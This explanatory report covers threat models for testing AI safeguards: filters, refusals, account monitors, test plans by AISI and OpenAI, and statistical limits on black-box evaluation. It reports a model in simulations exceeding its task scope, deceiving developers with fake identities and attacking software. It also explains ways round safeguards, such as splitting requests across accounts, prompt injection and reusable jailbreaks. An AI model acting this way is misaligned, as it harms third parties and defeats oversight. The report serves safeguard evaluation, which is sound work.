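# Threat models for evaluating AI safeguards: which attacks are tested and how simplifications shape the findings

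## What AI safeguards are and what a threat model specifies

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Developers of general-purpose assistants use several at once. They train the model to decline certain requests, run separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Evaluators test these safeguards by attacking them. No test can cover every possible attacker, so each test is based on a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they want to achieve and what means they have.

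The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts technical safeguards into techniques for developing safer models, monitoring and control during deployment, and tools for monitoring the wider ecosystem after deployment. According to the report, evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited, and developers vary widely in how much they disclose about them.

### One request and four safeguards

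A request to an AI assistant for help troubleshooting a laboratory experiment with a respiratory virus could come from a virologist doing routine work or from someone who wants a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with its most capable widely deployed model, gives this kind of request as an example of help that OpenAI restricts beyond what the model's training already rules out.

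An input filter is a classifier, separate from the assistant, that scores each message before the assistant receives it and blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two common ways to build one: give an existing language model a simple instruction to judge whether a text is harmful, or train a model for that job. In its simplest form, the filter checks only the request, so it can miss a harmless-looking question that would draw a dangerous answer.

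If the message passes, the model reads it along with the rest of the conversation and either answers or declines. This safeguard, called refusal, is learned in training and usually leaves the operator no threshold to adjust later. Astra is a partial exception, since OpenAI trained it with a second, stricter boundary that the company can switch on in riskier settings. The model's written response is harder to score than a filter's yes or no, because the model can decline outright, answer in generalities, or help with the harmless part.

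An output filter checks the answer, so it can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question. Some output filters work on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it writes. Where Astra uses these filters, a suspicious pattern makes the system pause the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it resume. All Astra conversations also go through a two-tier check, which OpenAI calls a misuse monitor although it works as an output filter. A fast classifier decides only whether the text concerns one of the sensitive domains (biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity). If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it belongs in a high-risk category.

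Account monitoring adds a record of each user's activity over time. The virologist and the would-be attacker may send the same message today, but their accounts will probably look different after a month. Astra accounts that reach set risk thresholds can go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, move it to a stricter blocking configuration, prompt the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account. Much of this can happen after the user has received the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains in its second key update that safeguards are layered this way so that one can prevent harm when another fails.

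### The parts of a threat model

In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) defined a threat model as a profile of attackers that describes their motivation and capabilities. "Capabilities" is too broad a term for a deployed assistant, because an attacker with one account and unlimited time poses a different problem from one with fifty accounts and a single afternoon. The table splits the profile into seven parts and fills them in for an invented attacker.

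| Part | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What counts as success | Working guidance through every step of producing a known pathogen |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the safeguards | Knows that filters exist, but not how they work |
| Access | Where the attacker can put text in and read results | The ordinary chat product |
| Feedback | What the attacker learns from each try | A refusal or a generic block message |
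| Attempts | How many tries the attacker can make | 200 messages in a month |
| Accounts | How many identities the attacker can use | One |
| Money and skill | What the attacker can buy, build or judge | A few hundred dollars and some undergraduate biology |

If one entry in this threat model changes and the attacker has twenty accounts instead of one, the filters and the model receive the same messages and catch them at the same rates, but a ban no longer ends the attack. When the attacker has only one account, a tester can run it until the account monitor closes it and count what got through. An attacker with twenty accounts still has nineteen after a ban, and can request each step from a different account so that no single history looks alarming. A test of this threat model has to include many accounts, divide tasks among them, and measure whether the monitor connects them. OpenAI includes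 this case in its cyber threat model for Astra, which covers users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

The attacker's goal matters as much. For biology, OpenAI distinguishes a novice pursuing a known pathogen from an expert pursuing a novel one. It worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. That may well be right, but scoring answers one at a time can't test it.

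A monitor's measured performance can depend heavily on the channel an attacker uses. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some transcripts, the user had split a harmful task into innocuous requests. In others, the harmful instruction arrived inside a tool result, such as an email the agent had opened, an attack known as prompt injection. The monitors were scored by AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 on the split tasks and 0.99 on the injections, while those that judged the content of the conversation fell to 0.52 on the injections. Testing the content-judging monitors only against malicious users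 would not have revealed this weakness. A language model wrote the agents' replies and simulated many of the tool results, so the exact gap in scores may not carry over to live systems.

### Where threat models for machine learning came from

Such profiles for learning systems date back to work on spam filters and intrusion detectors. Barreno and colleagues, extending a scheme they first published in 2006, sorted attacks along three axes. An attack can tamper with the training data or probe a finished system for existing weaknesses. It can aim to get harmful material through (false negatives) or to make the system block legitimate material (false positives). It can target one particular input or a broad class of them. The axes are independent, which gives eight classes of attack. An attempt to coax forbidden help out of a finished assistant, for example, probes for existing weaknesses and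 aims at false negatives.

Barreno and colleagues followed common practice in computer security and advised overestimating the attacker when in doubt. Much research then took this advice to its limit, assuming attackers who know a model completely and can compute its gradients, which show how to nudge an input to change the output.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that threat modelling had drifted away from the people who actually attack systems. Their threat model has four elements (goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy), and they wanted each to cover the whole system and include its cost. They reviewed 88 papers published at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 27% did not mention economics and only 20% experimented on real machine-learning systems. They also examined 100 phishing pages that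 had left a commercial detector unsure. The attackers had blurred logos, cropped them or restyled the company's name, which are simple tricks that need no mathematics. The sample makes such tricks more likely to appear, though, because a page good enough to pass as clearly harmless would never have entered it. The researchers say they cannot rule out gradient methods with certainty.

Their example from a 2021 competition is more convincing. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would pass them, and the rules favoured those who sent the fewest queries. The winning pair used 320 queries and made their last submission on day 42, while a contestant working alone used 608 and finished on day 12. The 42 days overstate the pair's work, because they deliberately waited to see how others fared. Still, which attack appears to take less effort depends on whether you count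 queries or elapsed time, so the table above lists skill and money separately from the number of attempts.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An evaluator can, as a precaution, give testers more than real attackers have, then estimate how much harder a successful attack would be for someone without those advantages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers take the first step by giving evaluation teams access equal to or greater than what they expect adversaries to have. The effort an attack requires has also changed since 2022. OpenAI now uses attacker models to write adversarial prompts, so the labour of writing them is a weaker barrier than it was.

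### Error rates and the operating point

Suppose a filter scores messages from 0 to 1, and an evaluator runs it on 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests. With the threshold at 0.5, it blocks 900 of the harmful requests and 200 of the harmless ones. Its catch rate is 90%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks, is 2%. With the threshold at 0.8, it might block only 700 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones, which would lower the rates to 70% and 0.2%. The threshold at which a filter runs is called its operating point, and it determines both rates. A catch rate means little without the false positive rate, since a filter that blocks everything catches 100% of harmful requests.

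False positives limit how strict a developer can make its safeguards. Misuse is rare in ordinary traffic, so even a low false positive rate blocks many harmless requests. At 2%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would block 20,000 of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. For the same reason, Pramod and colleagues cap false positives at 10% of harmless transcripts before comparing how much misuse each monitor catches, though that rate would be too disruptive for a high-volume commercial service.

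Results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested Astra before release, show why the catch rate and the false positive rate should be read together. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The catch rate rose by almost 17 points, and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 4.7%. These figures are not enough to tell how much of the increase in the catch rate comes from better discrimination between requests that should be refused and benign ones, and how much from a stricter setting.

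Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, in which an attack obtains what the test defines as harmful. The two rates can differ greatly. If an attacker tries 100 harmful requests ten times each and succeeds in 50 of the 1,000 attempts, the rate per attempt is 5%. If those 50 successes are spread across 40 requests, the rate per request is 40%. OpenAI publishes both kinds of result. On a fixed set of adversarial cyber prompts, Astra without its production filters refused 91.5%, an attack success rate of 8.5%. In a separate test with attackers who adjust over several turns, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts.

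### Two meanings of "black box"

Security researchers use "black box" to describe the access of an attacker who can only send inputs and see outputs, but they apply the term inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found that Co and colleagues gave their black-box attacker no knowledge of the target and no substitute data, while Suya and colleagues gave theirs ready-made local models trained for the same task. Papers also differ on whether the box is the model or the whole system around it. Pramod and colleagues use the term for a defender's monitors that read the full transcript but not the model's activations. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest dropping the term and stating what the attacker knows about each component.

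In the other meaning, an evaluator chooses to describe a safeguard as a closed box with a fixed catch rate, whatever anyone knows about its internals. "Component view" is a better name for this simplification because it does not depend on the evaluator's access. OpenAI let its own red team, the staff who attack the system to test it, read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and it told outside testers at which stage a block had occurred. Summarizing all of that as one success rate would produce a component view despite the privileged access. A tester with only the public chat window has black-box access, but can still send the same message fifty times, note when the answer changes, and record whether the model declined or something cut the answer off. A single rate would leave out those details.

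### The component view and what it discards

A real filter computes a score *S* for a request and blocks it if *S* is at or above the threshold *θ*. The score can depend on the request, on chance, and on what came before. An evaluator runs the filter on a set of harmful requests and takes the average:

*c* = the average, over the harmful requests in the test set, of P(*S* ≥ *θ*)

Everything up to this point is correct. The component view then treats *c* as the probability that the safeguard stops any harmful request, on any attempt, regardless of what the other safeguards did or what happened earlier. It uses a second number, the false positive rate, in the same way for harmless requests. This leaves out five things.

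- The distribution of scores. Two filters can each miss 10 harmful requests in 100. If the misses of one score just under the threshold, a slightly stricter setting repairs it. If the misses of the other score near zero, no tolerable setting will.
- Variation between samples. A catch rate of 90% may mean that the filter stops every harmful request nine times out of ten, or that it always stops nine requests and never the tenth. Pramod and colleagues average several readings from each monitor to obtain one suspicion score.
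- Correlation between safeguards. Two filters that each miss 10 requests may miss the same 10 or entirely different ones. OpenAI says that it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers in order "to decorrelate our safeguards".
- What each decision reveals. On Facebook, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, a spammer must get past checks for automation, for illegitimate account access and for abnormal activity before any classifier judges the content. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check was responsible and has to guess what to change. With the same catch rates and a message that named the layer, the attack would be easier.
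- History across requests. Facebook can give an account a lower rate limit after a merely suspicious score, and Astra refuses more on accounts that OpenAI considers risky, so the catch rate itself moves with past behaviour. Some harm also has no single request to catch. The split tasks in the benchmark of Pramod and colleagues run from three to thirteen requests, none of them sufficient alone.

Evaluators still have good reasons to take the component view. They only need to run a fixed set of prompts, count the blocks and publish two percentages. Testing an assembled system against inventive attackers takes far more resources. One measured portion of the automated attacks on Astra and its safeguards used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, and OpenAI left the attackers' own computing out of that figure. The two percentages also let a buyer compare vendors whose filters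 work in different ways, if both vendors ran the same prompts and the buyer compares them at the same false positive rate.

Evaluating safeguards one component at a time also does not require companies to reveal secrets. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report and withholds details that could help attackers. When a company withholds such details, counting blocked requests may be the only measurement available to outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum points out that testing each safeguard separately inside a company helps engineers find the weak component early. The same report recognises that components that work correctly alone can reveal new vulnerabilities when combined.

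The single rate is the right number for an attacker who sends one request to a system with one safeguard, if that request comes from the same mix as the test set. But attackers choose their requests. Barreno and colleagues put this problem at the centre of the subject in 2010, noting that many learning methods rely on the assumption that new data will resemble the training data, and that an attacker who controls some of the data can easily break that assumption.

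## How institutes and developers decide which attacks to test

Attackers choose their requests, so testers have to decide beforehand which choices to allow for. Developers and government institutes publish some of these decisions in test plans, guidance and system cards. These documents are good evidence of what testers planned to cover and under what conditions, but weaker evidence of how well they carried out those plans.

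Testers first narrow the range of attacks by choosing which kinds of harm to study. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, explained in October 2024 that its misuse tests focus on chemical and biological capabilities and on cyber offence because harm in those areas could be particularly large in scale. Choosing by scale prioritises rare attackers over common ones. That is sensible for a government, but rare attackers leave few past cases on which to base tests, so testers have to imagine much of what an attacker would do.

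### The UK institute's five steps

In February 2025 AISI published a five-step procedure for evaluating safeguards against misuse. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* outlines the steps, and the full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

The developer starts by stating what its safeguards have to achieve. AISI suggests taking an existing rule for users, such as a ban on malicious cyber attacks, and rewriting it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. AISI would also like the statement to set out the threat model by naming the threat actors and any assumptions. It calls this valuable but doesn't insist on it, so a developer could go through all five steps with a requirement about "users" in general, and a tester still wouldn't know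 whether to try one account or fifty.

Next, the developer lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusals and filters, stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as account bans, keep threat actors out altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. The list also helps readers of the results see which safeguards were tested. For example, if a developer promises not to close testers' accounts, the testers can learn a lot about its filters but nothing about its bans.

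The next step is to gather evidence. Red teams can attack the safeguards together or one at a time. Developers can also run existing datasets through the system or use AI to attack it automatically. AISI considers third parties important to this step, either to gather evidence or to assess the developer's evidence. Because attacks on single components count as evidence alongside attacks on the full set, evaluators can end up assessing safeguards component by component without anyone having argued for that approach.

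Safeguards that hold on release day may fail later, as people discover new jailbreaks (ways of asking that get a model past its safeguards). AISI therefore asks for a plan to reassess safeguards regularly, with methods that improve as the field does. Between model generations, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a single way of asking that works for most of the forbidden requests in a domain) rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Every system the institute tested was still open to some form of bypass.

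Hours of expert work are a useful measure of effort for an attacker who starts from scratch, but copying a posted jailbreak takes almost no effort. Only a new test after the jailbreak is posted would show whether it still works.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan justify the claim that its safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. AISI sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version without the sensitive parts. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example of such a justification. The decision can only be as specific as the requirement the developer began with. If that requirement ignored attackers with stolen accounts, evidence about the filters will not show whether the system can withstand those attackers.

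### Scale AI's case for realistic attackers

A developer can follow all five steps and still test against an attacker no one will face in practice. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) criticized academic research on similar grounds, arguing that the many conference papers on attacking language models did not, taken together, address the right problems. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Their position paper presents arguments but no new experiments.

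Wang and colleagues want testers to begin with a written specification of what a particular product may and may not do, because no single definition of harm fits every use. A tool for novelists, for example, may need to produce scenes that a maths tutor for children should not. With a specification, a tester knows what counts as a breach and how to measure it. Wang and colleagues also distinguish between models, products and systems, which researchers often conflate. A model is the trained network, a product is an application that someone builds on it, and a system is the product with its monitoring, staff, users and surroundings. They cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, which found that most covered the model but not the setting in which people would use it.

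A developer with lax rules can pass a test based on its own specification. Wang and colleagues discuss holding every model to one shared definition of harm instead. They grant that this would reveal more about risks to society, but they doubt that researchers could agree on the definition. As a compromise, they propose that testers also look beyond the specification, partly because nobody can write rules for threats that do not exist yet.

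Institutes and developers ask whether the attacker is the user or someone who can plant text where an agent will read it, what the attacker wants, how many such attackers there are, and whether they can keep querying the model. For chatbots, the answers lead testers to favour long conversations over single messages, because models hardened against single-message attacks remain highly vulnerable over several turns. Testers also think an attacker with black-box access should get a limited number of queries, since a real developer would patch the model or ban the user. An attacker who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) should be able to fine-tune it, or train it a little further, because an attacker who has the weights but can't fine-tune is unlikely to exist. Fine-tuning is generally enough to break the model's safeguards.

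The argument for testing whole systems is that a developer can still limit the harm after a safeguard fails. If harm builds up over many requests, a monitor that detects the pattern and bans the user in time may prevent most of it, even if several harmful answers got through. A test that stops at the first harmful answer would make such a system look worse than it is. Testing components separately can make a system look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the harm needs one answer or many.

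Another reason Wang and colleagues distrust scores is that a score depends on how many failed attacks the red team tries. A team that tries one jailbreak, succeeds and stops will report that the model failed 100% of the time. If the same team also tries 99 jailbreaks that don't work, it will report 1%, even though the model is equally vulnerable.

Wang and colleagues concede that testing with full access to a model's internals can still help a developer harden the model, even if the public will only reach it through an interface. If a tester with every advantage fails, a weaker attacker will probably fail too, whereas the failure of a realistic tester shows little about a slightly better attacker. But this holds only if the tester is stronger in every respect. A red-teamer who can read the model's private reasoning but works from one account is still weaker in one respect than an attacker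 with twenty accounts.

### What governments ask for

US guidance is voluntary. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST and now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. According to the summary in TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the recommendations are aimed mainly at the company that first develops a model and range from threat modelling to monitoring and disclosure.

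In its comments on the guidance, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked the institute to recommend subject-matter experts for red teams, have developers teach those teams the common ways around safeguards, and make sure the teams work with models in realistic deployment environments. CDT also wanted developers to tell the companies that build on their models how uncertain it is that a test result carries over.

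Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, to conduct and document adversarial testing. It does not specify what kind of attacker to test against, so two developers could both comply with tests that have little in common. The EU's code of practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to help show compliance, calls for safety measures that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning.

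*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, addresses this lack of comparability. It recommends shared benchmarks that report both results for each category of biological risk and false positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way of deploying a model, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. Like Scale AI, the report concludes that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and omit others, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

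### What OpenAI tested on Astra

The system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how one developer turns a broad threat model into particular tests. OpenAI wants its cyber safeguards to cover severe harm caused either by a malicious person using the model or by the model taking unauthorised action by itself. For misuse, it worked from scenarios such as a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For biology, OpenAI analysed three scenarios in depth, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker. It shared them with selected third parties but withheld the details from the public, so most outsiders cannot check whether the attackers are plausible.

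The cyber threat model includes reusable jailbreaks, repeated attempts, harmful work split across accounts, and trusted accounts that an attacker has taken over. The table compares four of the tests that OpenAI describes.

| | Multi-turn test | OpenAI's automated red-teaming | Four private red-teaming organisations | Gray Swan's prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Adapts to the model's answers over several turns | Reuses old jailbreaks, varies them and searches for new ones | Human experts with automated tools | Plants instructions in material that an agent reads |
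| Target | The model alone | The model with its safeguards | The model with its safeguards | A version of the model with safeguards on |
| Access | Messages and replies | Often the model's reasoning and internal safeguard policies too | A testing interface that reveals which stage blocked a request | Content that reaches the agent in coding, tool and computer tasks |
| Time or effort | A budget of *n* attempts | 200,000 GPU-hours for one portion | Not stated | 1,810 selected attacks |
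| Repeated attempts | One unsafe answer in *n* counts as a failure | Number not stated | Number not stated | Up to 15 per scenario |
| What counts as success | Help that could meaningfully advance a harmful request | For cyber, a working exploit or help in developing one | Forbidden help from a model that can still do the task well | A harmful action, such as data theft |
| Result | Astra did better than earlier models | Old jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits; new ones elicited help | No jailbreak met the criteria | 8.5% over 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

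The middle two columns show how much a finding depends on the threat model. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company then added mitigations. The four outside organisations reported none that met their criteria. OpenAI's testers had more access, and the criteria differed. For the outside teams, a jailbreak first had to get the model to do something prohibited. OpenAI then measured how much the jailbreak reduced the model's abilities, since some jailbreaks make a model compliant but less capable. The outside teams' finding of no jailbreaks therefore applies only to that definition and to the hours they spent searching, which are not stated.

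The table has no row for account bans because OpenAI does not say whether any of these testers could lose an account. It describes its enforcement separately and notes that the thresholds vary between products. The card also gives no separate results for attacks spread over several accounts or made from a hijacked trusted account, although OpenAI names both dangers in its threat model.

The second omission could matter a great deal because vetted security specialists get more permissive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks requesting a proof-of-concept exploit when the standard settings applied and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The programme does not remove every limit, as Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests under it. Individual members also have to turn on extra account security. Still,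 anyone who took over such an account would face very different safeguards from those in the ordinary product.

Coverage also varies with the interface used to access the model. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions does not run on Astra in one of the company's programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In another, the monitor checks requests without a persistent identifier one by one, but can't join them into a history or pause the conversation. These differences support GovAI's advice to report results for each deployment, since a single catch rate for "Astra" would average over several systems and an attacker can look for the weakest.

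### A test with the classifiers switched off

Some tests leave the safeguards out on purpose. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations with its cyber classifiers, the filters that should block activity such as supply-chain attacks, switched off. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) puts Astra's rate of completed attacks at 29.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

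In the simulation, Astra was given a security task with a limited scope and attacked software outside it. It created fake identities to deceive developers, posted comments against accurate security reviews and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model proposed the attack after AISI gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local parts, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks.

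The 29.2% measures how often the model finished an attack that nobody had requested, in these situations and without those filters. To turn it into a rate for the deployed product, one would also need *m*, the share of such attacks that the full set of safeguards would miss:

deployed rate = 29.2% × *m*

If the safeguards missed one attack in ten, the rate would fall to about 2.9%, and if they missed one in a hundred, to about 0.3%. AISI's test gives no estimate of this miss rate, *m*. A filter's miss rate on a list of harmful prompts can't be used instead, because an attack of this kind has many steps. The filter gets several chances to stop it, and an agent that is blocked may try another way. Even with a good value for *m*, the formula would only apply to tasks like those in the simulation, which ordinary users may rarely set. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, since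 Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were not real.

Switching the filters off makes sense if the aim is to learn how the model behaves without them. A filter that blocked every run would have hidden the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison, a software developer, quotes AISI as saying it deliberately disables developers' cyber classifiers. Testing without filters can also be dangerous. In an earlier cyber evaluation, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 runs an agent had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers disabled.

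In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, where it told the models to gain administrative control. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had again disabled the safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

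These models were acting on instructions, so the results measure what they can do, not how often they overstep. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. That is a fair point about scope, but it doesn't establish how many of the 12 successes those safeguards would have prevented.

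### Attacks that a test plan leaves out

OpenAI had also tested Astra for unauthorised attacks, and its results ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the opposite order from AISI's. In AISI's simulation, Astra was the worse of the two by more than four to one. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and planted a second target in the surrounding infrastructure, so that a model could cheat by attacking something outside its assignment. At the highest reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases, and Astra did so in none.

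Both results can be correct because the tests used different targets. OpenAI planted two services inside a hacking exercise, while AISI's test included an outside software project and reviewers whom the model could deceive. Astra may have learned to leave targets like OpenAI's alone, but not targets like AISI's. OpenAI had warned that a rate of zero in its test did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

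A careful reader of the system card in early September could tell exactly what the planted-target test covered, but not whether a different target would reverse the ranking. Other people established that with another test, which appeared 25 days after the card. AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide to which behaviour to test next, and regards how to find failures that no earlier model has shown as an urgent and open technical question.

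## What mathematical results say about testing from the outside

Astra scored zero on OpenAI's planted targets, but the true failure rate could still be above zero, by an amount that depends on the number of trials. Suppose a safeguard stops all 300 harmful requests that a tester sends. If its true failure rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

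This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 requests are ten requests, each reworded thirty ways, and all the rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run only ten trials and the bound rises to about 26%. Automated attackers that vary old jailbreaks, as some of OpenAI's do, probably produce many related attempts.

The calculation also assumes that future requests will come from the same mix as the test requests. For example, a safeguard might always fail on one obscure topic, which makes up 0.5% of the mix, and never fail on anything else. It would have a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials. A tester who then reported a failure rate below 1% would be correct, since the average over the mix is 0.5%. But an attacker who discovered the topic would succeed every time by asking only about that. The bound is still useful for estimating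 how often ordinary users will get a harmful answer by accident, if the test requests resemble theirs.

### Behaviour that depends on a hidden condition

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong an estimate can be when deployment differs from the test. The preprint considers a model that behaves differently under a hidden condition that is rare in testing but common in use. One example is a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and then used only in a snowy region.

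In the basic version, the evaluator draws inputs at random from the test mix, sees only the outputs, and estimates the average harm in deployment. The table lists the four quantities that matter, with values for an invented assistant that refuses harmful requests in every language except Swahili.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Number of test inputs | 100 |
| *ε* | Largest share of test inputs that meet the hidden condition | 0.001 (1 in 1,000 is in Swahili) |
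| *δ* | Smallest share of deployment inputs that meet it | 0.2 (1 in 5 is in Swahili) |
| *L* | Difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs that meet the condition and inputs that don't | 1 |

Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one and proves that, for at least one of them, the evaluator's average error will be at least

(*δL* / 4) × (1 − *ε*)^*m*

The second factor is the chance that no test input meets the condition. When that happens, the safe and unsafe models give the same answers, so the evaluator must make the same estimate for both. Their true levels of harm differ by at least *δL*, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one. The 4 is conservative, because even an evaluator who chose the midpoint would be off by at least *δL*/2 in those cases.

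In the example, the true failure rate is either 0 or 20%. A test of 100 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no Swahili, and the bound on the error is 4.5 percentage points. With 3,000 inputs, the chance of missing Swahili falls to 5% and the bound to about 0.25 points. The result therefore matters when a test is too small to be likely to include the rare condition. Srivastava calculates that an evaluator needs 2,996 random inputs for a 95% chance of meeting a condition that holds for one in 1,000. The zero-failure bound uses the same arithmetic.

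Red teams don't usually pick their inputs at random, though. A tester who thought about languages would write some requests in Swahili and find the fault in minutes. Srivastava has a second bound for evaluators who choose each input in the light of earlier answers:

(*εL* / 4) × (1 − *mε*)

The proof scatters the hidden condition at random over all possible inputs, so a cleverer search can't find it any faster. But this also makes the condition rare in deployment, so the guaranteed error falls to only about 0.02 percentage points with the same values for *ε*, *L* and *m*.

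A condition that is common in deployment but that skilled testers still can't find requires a further assumption from cryptography. Someone in deployment must hold a secret that lets them set off the unsafe behaviour, and the evaluator must have no way to run the model's internal check for that secret. This would describe a deliberately planted backdoor, but it poorly describes an ordinary assistant whose refusals have unintended gaps.

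Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case constructions and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. The preprint also extends the second bound to cases where the safe and unsafe models differ only partly. Srivastava claims that the extended formula matches the original when the models differ completely, but the extended formula gives zero in that case. The bound for random sampling doesn't depend on this extension.

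Milder versions of the problem do occur. OpenAI and AISI got different results on Astra's unauthorised attacks, which suggests that the model's behaviour depended on something that differed between the two simulations. Testers who vary their tests can therefore find at least some hidden conditions.

A defender of outside testing can also reply that security only has to make attacks difficult, and that an attacker who sees only outputs faces the same search as the tester. If one request in 1,000 works and the attacker has no clue which, 200 messages give about an 18% chance of finding one. Bans and message limits then offer real protection. This argument is strong for a lone attacker but weaker once someone publishes a working request. It doesn't apply to the driver in the snow, who meets the condition without looking for it.

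### Finite tests and claims about "never"

Some claims about safeguards cover every future interaction rather than a rate. For example, a developer might promise that its account monitor will never let a user continue after three flagged requests. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove that an evaluator cannot establish this kind of claim, called an unbounded property, by observing a defence on only finitely many interactions.

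The proof compares two defences that behave identically throughout the test, after which one stays safe and the other doesn't. The evaluator sees the same behaviour from both and must reach the same verdict, so a verdict of "safe" would be wrong for one of them. This is a version of the problem of induction. It doesn't contradict the zero-failure bound, which concerns a rate and assumes that the future resembles the test.

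The proposition matters more in practice for some safeguards than for others. A filter with fixed weights and no memory performs the same computation on every message, so engineers have good grounds to rule out a sudden change in how it behaves, although it may still fail on inputs that nobody has tried. An account monitor keeps a count of flagged requests, which might reset to zero whenever a server restarts, and a tester who sent 10,000 messages in one afternoon could easily miss that. Developers also update their safeguards, so earlier observations may be about code that no longer runs.

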